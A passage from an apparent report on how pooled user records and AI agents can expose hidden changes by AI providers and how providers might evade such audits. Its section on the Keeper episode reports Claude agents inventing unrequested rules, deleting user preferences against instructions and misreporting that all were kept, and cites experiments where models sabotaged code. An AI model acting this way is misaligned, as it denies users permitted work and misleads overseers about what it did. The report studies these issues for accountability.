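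A pool whose records included idle time could have done better. If the bug lowered the quality of affected sessions by one standard deviation, the earlier formula implies that about 60 sessions with a long break and 60 without would probably have revealed it, even if the pool didn't know in advance which factor to check. But the bug didn't appear in most command-line sessions, so the agents would also have had to record which version of the product they were using.

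Anthropic reversed all three changes and reset subscribers' usage limits. It said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and it would test every change to the hidden instructions more widely and release risky changes gradually. It also said it was able to find the faults because users had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

Some complaints continued after the explanation. InfoQ reports that Reddit users found Claude Code was passing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. This was visible only in detailed logs. Another user said the instructions to be brief were still there after Anthropic announced it had removed them.

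### The limits that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a restriction that users had no practical way of seeing. It limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on. Anthropic described the restriction in the model's 319-page system card, a safety document. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, after another blogger, Jonathon Ready, highlighted it.

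Anthropic said it could limit Fable 5 by altering the user's prompt, retraining a small part of the model, or applying steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model, and the user would not be told. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

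AI researchers objected at once, and on June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic responded by making the restriction visible, though it did not remove it. Flagged requests would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, with notice to the user, and developers using the API would receive a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company said. Users had little time to see how the visible version worked, because Fable 5 was off public access in late June under a US export-control directive, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

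The check that exposed the Codex rerouting would have found nothing here, because the model's name would have been correct. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the original practice as a switch to a weaker model, but Anthropic introduced that switch only afterwards. A pool that made the same mistake could have tested for model substitution and cleared the company.

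Anthropic disclosed the limits on the day they took effect, so users had no chance to detect them on their own first. The general public would have had almost no chance of detecting them anyway, as the earlier sample-size calculation with the 0.03% figure showed. AI developers might have been able to. If nearly all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average number of requests, around 30% of their requests would have been affected. They probably send many more than average, which would lower the share. If they sent ten times the average, it would be 3%. Even that could be detectable if several of them compared results on the same kinds of request. But these organisations compete with one another, and might not want to share what they were asking.

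### Rumours about GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 users suspected that OpenAI had quietly reduced how much GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, reasoned. The evidence for this is poor. Users had been asking OpenAI's models for their "juice", a number they believed reflected the reasoning setting. The Chinese blogger 宝玉 passed on a tip about using this test during Sol's gradual release. According to the tip, an answer of 128 meant the user had Sol, and any other answer meant GPT-5.5, which answered 768 on a high setting.

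According to that account, 128 was Sol's normal value from the start. Someone who had seen a higher number from another model or at another setting could easily mistake the difference for a cut. A model's answer about its own configuration is also weak evidence, for the same reason that its answer about its own name is.

OpenAI did make changes at the time. In a July 12 post quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said they would make Sol "more efficient across the board" and use less of people's allowance. Less reasoning would have that effect, but so would faster software or better reuse of earlier calculations. Sottiaux promised to share the exact impact later.

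Users had much stronger evidence of a different reduction. OpenAI's servers send Codex a list of settings for each model, and users who had saved this list saw that Sol's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, had shrunk from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 around July 13. Sottiaux said the larger window had used up more of people's subscriptions than OpenAI intended and would return within days. In early August, users were still asking for it back.

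One forum member believed the context window had shrunk from about a million tokens, the figure OpenAI advertises for developers who use the model directly. Another member used the recorded settings to correct this, but nobody could correct the claim about reasoning in the same way.

### When comparing notes worked

Set side by side, the episodes differ most in the evidence that users had:

| Episode | Main evidence | Time to an explanation | What changed |
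|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT routing | Names of substitute models | Within the month | OpenAI confirmed the wider scope |
| Codex rerouting | Model name in a log | Users had the model's name a week after launch | Notices, and a plan to check requests instead of accounts |
| Claude Code | Session logs and many complaints | Seven weeks after the first change | Anthropic reversed all three changes |
| Fable 5 limits | Anthropic's own disclosure | None needed | Visible fallback within days |
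| GPT-5.6 Sol | Recorded settings for the window, "juice" for reasoning | The same day for the window, none found for reasoning | The window was still smaller in early August |

Complaints often revealed that something broad had happened, but they rarely identified the cause unless the software itself had recorded it. A single subscriber could identify GPT-5.2 from one line of a log, but no one traced a bug that depended on an hour's break, despite thousands of Claude Code sessions. Users could also identify the context window and the delegation to Haiku, because both left an exact entry in their records.

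In May 2026, users said that GPT-5.5 had become worse in Codex, and on May 15 Sottiaux acknowledged that two bugs had degraded it over the previous 48 hours. The fix was complete a day later, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. That was much faster than at Anthropic, where the faults overlapped and the worst one affected only some sessions.

Users can't easily infer the cause of a change from the quality of the answers, because the software around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzles with two configurations of that software. Sol scored roughly three times as high and wrote one-sixth as much when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed old material to make room. A user who saw a change that large would naturally assume the provider had swapped the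 model.

Users sometimes noticed selective treatment. They caught OpenAI's routers switching particular messages and accounts to different models, each with its own name. The Fable 5 limits were narrower and left no different model name for users to spot, and the public learned of them because Anthropic disclosed them. This contrast suggests that selective treatment may be harder to notice when it is narrower and the model's name doesn't change. But these five episodes can't show how often comparing notes fails, because a restriction that no company disclosed and no user noticed would not be among them.

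None of the episodes is known to involve exploitation of vulnerable users. OpenAI meant its treatment of distressed people to protect them, and the Fable 5 limits were aimed at organisations with considerable expertise. The users affected by the Claude Code faults were not selected for being unlikely to complain. Problems are also easier to detect in coding tools, because their users keep logs, know how to analyse them and notice quickly when a program stops working. People who ask for advice about debt have none of these advantages.

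### Why providers act without telling users

The most common reason providers give for hidden or automatic treatment is to prevent misuse. OpenAI points out that the knowledge needed to defend a computer system also helps people attack one, so it can't refuse every question about hacking. Instead, it looks at signs of who is asking and gives verified users more freedom. OpenAI is open about treating accounts differently, since a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-5.6* lists "account-level signals" and "differentiated access" among the company's safeguards.

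These safeguards also catch people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and acknowledges that this can cause friction for harmless users. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The fallback is much the same as in February, except that users now know about it and choose it.

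*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and restrict very few harmless requests by mistake.

Anthropic seems to have kept the new safeguard secret more for convenience than out of necessity. Secrecy does let a provider keep a narrower safety margin, because offenders don't know where the boundary is. But Anthropic's safeguards against biological and cyber misuse were visible from the start, though the harm they guard against is at least as serious, and the company was able to make the new one visible within days of the outcry. Secrecy also meant that people affected by a mistake would not know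 it. A researcher who sees a request fall back to Opus 4.8 can rephrase it, complain or use another company's model, but might build on a subtly worse answer without noticing.

Critics also questioned the motive. Anthropic said in the system card that it was responding to recent models' ability to speed up their own development, and that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. It later told Fortune that the limits also kept foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. This would remove the conflict of interest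 but would not address the misuse Anthropic feared from others.

OpenAI's reason for switching models in emotional conversations was care for the user. Critics answered that switching without telling users was patronising and blurred the line between protecting children and restricting adults. The objection has some force, since the router also rerouted harmless personal messages. But someone in acute distress who learns that the system has classified them as a risk may stop talking to it, so a notice to them needs more careful wording than a notice to a programmer.

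The changes to Claude Code had ordinary motives, speed and cost. Anthropic said it had lowered the reasoning effort because the software sometimes seemed to freeze, and had cleared old reasoning so sessions would resume faster. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that "latency" was an excuse for saving money on idle sessions. Speed and cost are hard to separate, because fewer tokens make a reply both quicker and cheaper, and Anthropic has said that computing power is scarce across the industry. Another commenter said it felt deceptive to publish test scores and then change the hidden instructions behind them, and asked the company to at least tell users when it did.

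Anthropic's claim of "very few false positives" and OpenAI's "very small portion of traffic" both rest on the companies' own counts. If every fallback came with a visible notice and a reason, members' agents could record both with the request that caused it, making it much easier for the pool to count how often legitimate work triggers a safeguard.

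## How a provider could evade or block the pool

A provider that worries about a pool can treat its users better, which is what the pool is for, or try to keep the pool from finding anything. No provider appears to have faced a pool of agents yet, so the evidence comes from companies that evaded other tests, from theory, and from disputes over whether shopping agents may use a website.

### Recognising testers

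From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. In a laboratory the wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers, and the software used clues like this to decide when to switch the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some US models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the fraud by measuring exhaust while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

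An online service can watch who is checking it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search the library for scams. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, which was cheaper than vetting advertisers systematically.

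An AI provider could try to spot testers by looking for accounts that are new, buy nothing and send the same questions on a schedule. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes what testers would have to do to escape notice. The paper studies a registry that records who owns each AI agent and which agents may contact one another. Users check the registry by making requests whose right answer they already know. For example, a user registers an agent, cancels the registration and then tries to reach the agent.

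This works only if the registry can't tell the testers from other users. Laws and colleagues assume it can't, and they name this assumption as the method's main limitation. Testers should use the same software as other users, connect from similar networks, keep realistic hours and run their checks at random times.

Their formula shows how much depends on this. If a provider cheats on a share α of requests, a check notices cheating with probability q, and testers make m checks per round, the average number of rounds until the first detection is

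1 / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)

Suppose that the provider cheats on 1% of requests, and that testers make four checks an hour and notice whenever the provider cheats on one. They would take about 25 hours on average to detect the cheating. If the provider recognises 99% of the checks and answers those honestly, they would take about 104 days. If it recognises all of them, the testers would never detect the cheating.

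Real users' agents are harder to single out because they don't have to ask anything special. A member who wants a refund would have asked the airline's assistant about it anyway, and the agent only keeps a record. The member's account has years of purchases behind it and is in normal use during the test, like a car tested on ordinary roads. A provider that wanted to avoid being caught would have to treat every such customer well.

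A provider can still identify people who monitor it through real accounts. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules. Uber looked for people who often opened the app near government offices, and for payment cards linked to institutions such as police credit unions. It then showed these people a false version of the app with cars that did not exist.

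A provider could also learn to recognise accounts that belong to a pool. Sixty accounts that ask an identical question in one afternoon would be easy to spot. The agents could vary the wording and spread the question over a month, but that would make the answers harder to compare. A better disguise would be for an agent's maker to have every copy keep logs and send encrypted messages, whether or not its user has joined, and for the pool to discard the messages from non-members. This needs the maker's help, and some of the largest makers are also providers.

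### Audits that hide their questions

Regulators usually announce an audit, so they can't rely on their queries passing as those of ordinary users. Godinot and colleagues show how few answers a provider must falsify when it knows the questions. Suppose a regulator sends 400 cases, 200 from each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point wider than the rules allow. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a point, so the provider can pass by changing two.

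The regulator can include check questions that it asked earlier as an ordinary customer, so it already knows the true answers. Even with 50 check questions, it would have only a 22% chance of catching a provider that changed two answers out of 400.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the regulator's questions in a larger set. The provider answers the whole set and commits to its answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't alter them later. The regulator then fetches only the answers it wants through *private information retrieval*, a way to read database entries without revealing which ones. The provider doesn't know which answers to falsify, so it has to make the whole set look fair.

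The researchers calculated the effect for simple yes-or-no classifiers on three real datasets, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of its unfairness and the regulator had 50 check questions:

| Task and groups compared | Falsified answers, known questions | Falsified answers, hidden questions | Detection, known questions | Detection, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
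| Reoffending, by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection stays poor in the last row because the gap to hide is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the cases. A provider that singled out a small minority would have the same advantage.

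The improvement also depends on the provider leaving a wide safety margin. If the provider instead reduced the gap in the whole set exactly to the legal limit, it would falsify the same share of answers as when it knew the questions, and the check questions would be no more likely to expose it. But it would fail the audit about half the time, because a random sample often shows a slightly larger gap than the whole set.

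This method needs a regulator who can compel the provider to take part, so a pool couldn't use it alone, but it could supply the check questions. Its members' records show what the provider told real customers before anyone announced an audit, and the provider wouldn't know which records the regulator had. With a chat assistant, the regulator would have to compare many answers at once, because the model rarely gives the same answer twice, even when the provider is honest.

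*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a related use of outside information. The auditor starts with a set of models that the provider could plausibly be using for the task, and becomes suspicious if the provider's answers fit none of them. Godinot and colleagues point out that this works only while the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects. A pool could base such expectations on its unpublished records.

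### Moving the harm to people outside the pool

If a provider can tell who belongs to the pool, it can treat members well and exploit everyone else. In the earlier worked example, a pool covering 10% of a million users made it unprofitable to exploit more than about 2,400 people. That assumed the provider chose its victims without knowing who the members were. If it can recognise some of them, it leaves those people alone:

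| Share of members the provider recognises | Exploitation pays up to about |
|---|---|
| None | 2,400 users |
| Half | 5,000 users |
| 90% | 32,000 users |
| All | All 900,000 non-members |

If the provider can recognise nine in ten members, the pool is about as weak as one a tenth of the size whose members it can't recognise. Recruiting more members helps little if the provider can recognise the new ones too.

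In the 1990s, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can find the car after a theft. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so LoJack discourages them from stealing any car in the area. A steering-wheel lock is visible, so a thief can take a different car instead. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the owners who paid for LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit.

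A provider may not need to identify individual members if it knows what kinds of people rarely join. Suppose the pool covers 10% of users but only 1% of those over 75 on the free plan. If this group is large enough, a provider that targets only its members can profitably exploit about 36,000 people. The people most likely to be missing from the pool can't pay for an agent, don't trust one with their email or find it hard to set up. OpenAI, for instance, offers its agents only on paid plans. Some of these people are also attractive targets, since models in the earlier experiments exploited customers who said they were short of money.

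Free membership would remove one obstacle, but people would still need an agent and the confidence to use it. Default membership would reach far more of them. But the records can include debts and illnesses, and where European law requires consent, silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. An agent's maker could enrol everyone in something narrower, such as a yes-or-no count with random noise added, and ask before sharing anything more. A pool could also recruit where its coverage is weakest, perhaps through libraries and debt advice charities. In a group of 50,000 people, 5,000 recruits would bring coverage to 10%.

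An AI system could learn to move harm in this way without anyone planning it. If agents warn members about bad advice, members will give it a thumbs-down, while other users may keep rating it highly. Training on those ratings would favour a model that tells the two groups apart, as the therapy chatbot in the earlier simulation learned to do. Nobody appears to have tested whether a pool would have this effect, but the possibility is a reason to keep members' ratings from standing out.

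### Making cases impossible to compare

A provider can also make every customer's deal different. If a subscription has 20 optional features, there are 1,048,576 possible bundles, so a million subscribers could each have a different one. If the provider also gave each customer a personal discount, no two bills would be directly comparable.

The pool can estimate what each feature adds to the bill instead of looking for two identical bundles. It can then check whether some kinds of people consistently pay more than the estimates predict. With 20 features, it has to estimate 21 numbers, one for each feature and one for the basic price, and a few hundred bills could be enough. The method works less well if features affect one another's prices, because there are 190 pairs of features and allowing for all of them would take many more bills. A discount for a reason the agents never recorded would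 also look like favouritism.

Answers shaped by long memory are harder to compare between users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* explains that a personalised service responds to a user's history, which its earlier recommendations helped shape. Two people who start out alike can therefore have such different histories after two years that neither has a close match. Test accounts that behave identically, like those in that study, avoid this problem, but a provider may recognise them.

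The pool can answer some questions without a match. For example, an airline passenger who can freely choose between a refund and a smaller voucher is better off with the refund, whatever the assistant remembers about them. Agents could count how often the assistant recommends a clearly worse option and check who receives that advice. This would miss subtler harm, because most choices between jobs, treatments or investments have no option that is worse for everybody.

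An agent could also ask the same question with the service's memory on and off. If the advice is more profitable for the provider when memory is on, the pool has reason to investigate without having to compare two people. But the provider decides whether users can turn memory off, and an answer without memory may be worse for innocent reasons.

Much of the variation in service between customers is useful to them, so a pool can't treat it as evidence of bad intent. A provider could make customers' experiences impossible to compare by tailoring its service well to each customer, even if it isn't trying to evade the pool.

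### Refusing access

The simplest way to stop an agent from recording what a company does is to keep it out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). Both rules would hurt a pool, because a provider can easily treat agents differently once they identify themselves, and the public pages don't include anyone's order history.

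In March 2026 a judge barred Comet from customers' accounts, finding that Amazon was likely to win under federal and California computer-hacking laws. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on August 4. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. The court reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the customer using it is the one who "accesses" Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using agents.

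The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* calls the decision a win for independent journalism and research. But the court limited its ruling to hacking law and the facts before it, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the customers themselves.

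The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Muse's users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves relied on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). On December 1 a judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

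Amazon has reasons unrelated to avoiding scrutiny. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, and it argues that an app that buys from other businesses should respect their decision not to take part. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Perplexity accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, which agents don't see. A pool would face the same mixture of motives, which a court might find hard to separate.

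The ruling may protect some agents more than others. In the Comet case, customers reached Amazon through their own computers, while Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what an agent's maker does itself. A pool whose agents ran on members' own devices would therefore be closer to the facts the court accepted.

US rulings on research also leave providers able to enforce their terms. In the Sandvig case, a federal court held in 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms by creating false profiles to test for discrimination was not a crime under the hacking law. The website could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* therefore overstates the decision when it cites the case as having allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms. The analytics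 company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

A provider can also act without going to court, by disabling the accounts of a pool's members. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting privacy and complying with an FTC order. An FTC official replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest. People who depend on a service for work may not join a pool if they could lose their accounts.

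If a provider blocks agents, members can still contribute receipts from their email. These show what people bought and how much they paid, but not the offers they rejected.

European law gives people another way to get their records. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must normally give people a copy of their personal data within a month, though it can take two more for complex requests. The right of access also covers the company's inferences about someone, which could include a score for how likely they are to complain. A separate right to portability lets people move data to another service in a machine-readable form. It covers what they supplied and what the company observed them doing, but not its inferences. The Digital Markets Act requires the very large platforms that the European Commission designates to provide continuous, real-time access free of charge.

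People have already pooled records they obtained through such rights. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK, whose data protection law closely follows the GDPR. They found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share rose and the differences between drivers grew, a combination of changes that no single driver's records could have shown.

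These rights are slower and narrower than direct access. The provider prepares the copy, and one that arrives after a month is too late to warn someone about today's advice. Companies can also withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that people don't have to explain why they want a copy. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Depending on the final wording, a company might use that to refuse requests made for a pool.

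### What evasion costs the provider

A company that evades a pool needs people to write the code, choose whom to spare and keep the system working, and any of them can reveal the evasion. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions from superiors and told California regulators that the cars behaved differently in tests. Uber's Greyball became public because current and former employees talked to The New York Times and supplied documents. Reuters also based its report about Meta on internal documents.

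Courts can also demand records. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by data on Perplexity's own servers. Destroying evidence carries its own risk. Some Volkswagen employees deleted documents in the diesel emissions scandal, which has cost the company more than €30 billion. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, the charges included obstruction of justice.

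Suppose ten people know about a scheme to spare pool members, and each has a 2% chance per year of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so within five years is 64%. If the scheme earns $18 million by taking $20 from each of the 900,000 non-members, it loses money on average once exposure costs more than about $28 million. That threshold is far above the $2 million in the worked example, but exposure would also be more damaging here, because code that checks whether a customer belongs to a pool is harder to explain innocently than a gap in quality between two groups, which may be an accident.

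## False reports and agents with divided loyalties

On November 24, 2026, the startup founder Pietro Schirano accused Anthropic's Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Within days other developers made similar accusations, and several supported them with audits by a rival company's AI. The episode resembled an unorganised pool, since users compared what one provider's product had done to them and AI agents read the records.

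### The Keeper logs

The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, founder of the AI matchmaking company Keeper. He asked Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, to audit Keeper's code for subtle sabotage by Anthropic's models. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged software that estimates IQ. Kozloski then published four redacted exhibits and a timeline. An engineer had assembled the timeline from Claude's logs, staff messages and the code's history, and Neon had summarised it.

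Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article, gives Keeper's version of events. On October 20, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked Claude to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside. Half an hour later, another helper did the same with skin tone. On October 22, Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Claude's review agent then said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them anyway. In November, Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was in.

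Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so someone who asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes.

Pearl's *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026) quotes Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Arbus's reply that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He blamed what the company calls "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic has seen the same behaviour in its own work. Arbus advised users to have Claude list and remove such rules.

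The published code is good evidence that Claude removed preferences Keeper had wanted to keep, but it is disputed whether Claude did so silently. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences", and that the summary sent for code review also included a line about it. Kozloski replied that no human reads every line at a company that ships about a million lines a week, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

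Nothing published so far establishes intent. Mint reported that Kozloski had not released the logs behind the IQ claim, and *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reported that no independent investigation was known as of November 28.

Some of the other complaints may have more ordinary causes. Anthropic openly limited how much Claude Fable 5.2 learned about a few skills that speed up AI development, so it performs at about the level of the older Opus 5.5 in those areas. That might disappoint a researcher, but it can't explain what happened at Keeper, where the code lists Opus 5.5 itself as co-author. Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, also tends to give up early, which could easily look like sabotage to a user. In Anthropic's tests on open-ended research tasks, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty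 sessions, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*.

The suspicion had some basis, though. Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5 for its first two days in June, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes experiments in which leading models sabotaged code. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested four earlier Claude models for sabotage of AI safety research, and none started any sabotage unprompted, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. Those tests did not cover the newer models or commercial work like Keeper's.

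### How an AI auditor can spread a suspicion

Kozloski's question to Neon presupposed that there might be sabotage, and other users asked more leading questions. A developer called Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". The game developer Youssof Al Toukhi complained that Claude had written 58 unwanted policies into a game. Al Toukhi's own audit attributed only about 40 of these to AI agents and the rest to teammates or to defaults that nobody had built.

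As in the earlier search of 10,000 groupings, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 10,000 developers ask a model to look for sabotage, only ten of their projects contain any, and the leading question makes the model interpret ordinary mistakes as sabotage in 20% of the others. If developers post only when the model reports sabotage, the public sees about 2,000 apparent confirmations, nearly all of them wrong, and none of the roughly 8,000 audits that found nothing.

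These confirmations are not independent either, because they all came from one model with the same habit of interpretation. AI agents may also be quick to suspect one another. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same software in three different languages, every model it tested soon assumed that the other agents were impeding it on purpose, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*. The other agents were impeding it, but because they were following their instructions.

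Questioning the accused model is no better. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, warns that a model will almost always apologise when an angry user confronts it, even if it made a good choice. One user who pressed Claude about Keeper got it to write "That was sabotage of that user, full stop" and to admit that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Breunig had also found that Claude changed many settings at once during experiments without saying so. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed this. GPT and GLM models had similar problems, so the behaviour is poor evidence of a plot by one company.

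A fair audit would hide which model wrote the code and ask for every departure from the instructions, whoever made it. It would also include some innocent code to measure how often the auditor raises false alarms. In an Anthropic audit with such controls, the auditors identified three models trained to sabotage and did not flag two benign ones. Five models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, but the design at least allowed the auditors to conclude that a model was benign.

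Comparisons between models need similar care. The pixel artist Astropulse showed that an image model built with Claude still produced broken sprites after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon made clean ones after 4,000. Arbus objected that the Neon session had started from Claude's work. If so, Neon may have benefited from that work, and the test did not compare the two under equal conditions.

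According to Keeper's logs, a different agent picked up the invented rule in November and applied it to a new task. Agents in a pool could pass on a false accusation in the same way if they read one another's findings, so each should record its own judgment before seeing the others'.

### Fake members, smears and bought praise

Those reports may all have been sincere. A pool whose findings cost companies money would also attract deliberate lies, and the easiest way to tell many at once is a *fake-identity attack*, in which one party joins under many invented identities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't rule out such attacks except under unrealistic conditions, for example that all participants have similar computing power and prove it at the same moment.

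Strict significance thresholds give little protection against false reports. For example, an airline's assistant might recommend a voucher to 20% of customers, both overall and in a group of 60 similar members. If a rival added 21 fake members to that group who all reported the recommendation, the group's rate would rise to 41%, which would be statistically significant even after correcting for a search of 10,000 groupings. In a group of 6,000, the rival would need about 180 fakes to pass the same threshold. The narrow groups that make selective exploitation detectable are therefore also the easiest to corrupt.

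The provider can use the same trick to hide real harm. If the assistant steers half of the 60 members toward the voucher, the pool will detect it, but thirteen fake customers who report good advice would be enough to bring the result back under the threshold.

Businesses have posted fake reviews on review sites for years. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, whose software had filtered out about 16% as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious praise when their reputations were weak, and to receive suspicious criticism when they faced more competition.

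Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier (2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked could. A small independent owner has more to gain from faking reviews than a large chain, which risks a scandal that affects all its hotels. They estimated that a hotel next door to a small owner's independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews on TripAdvisor than an isolated hotel, and that a small owner's independent hotel had about seven more fake positive reviews there than a large owner's chain hotel.

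Customers can also lie for their own benefit. eBay prohibits "feedback extortion", in which a buyer threatens a bad rating to get something the seller never promised. A pool with a fixed threshold would make such threats more valuable. In the earlier worked example, 20 reports cost a provider $2 million, so 20 members acting together could demand a large payment for staying quiet, even if nothing had happened to them.

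A partial remedy is to have agents file each record automatically and let nobody withdraw it, which leaves members with much less to sell. A refund would be added to the record as a later event, without erasing the original harm. These rules would also stop providers from buying back bad reports with gift cards, the practice that destroyed reputations in Pei's model.

Rankings can be fragile even without fraud. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied platforms where users vote for the better of two models' answers. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes out of more than 57,000 changed which model ranked first. In both votes, the new top model had lost to a much weaker one. The ranking formula estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, so such upsets have an unusually large effect.

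The new leader was another version of GPT-4, so the two models were probably almost equally good, and a user who picked either would have lost little. But a provider could still advertise first place. MIT's *Study* (2026) reports that many of the influential votes looked like user errors, such as misclicks. The ranking was more robust on a platform with expert judges and better questions, where changing the leader required removing 83 of 2,575 evaluations. A pool that compared providers could run the same check before publishing, and call the result a tie if removing a handful of records would change the leader.

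### Receipts and reputations

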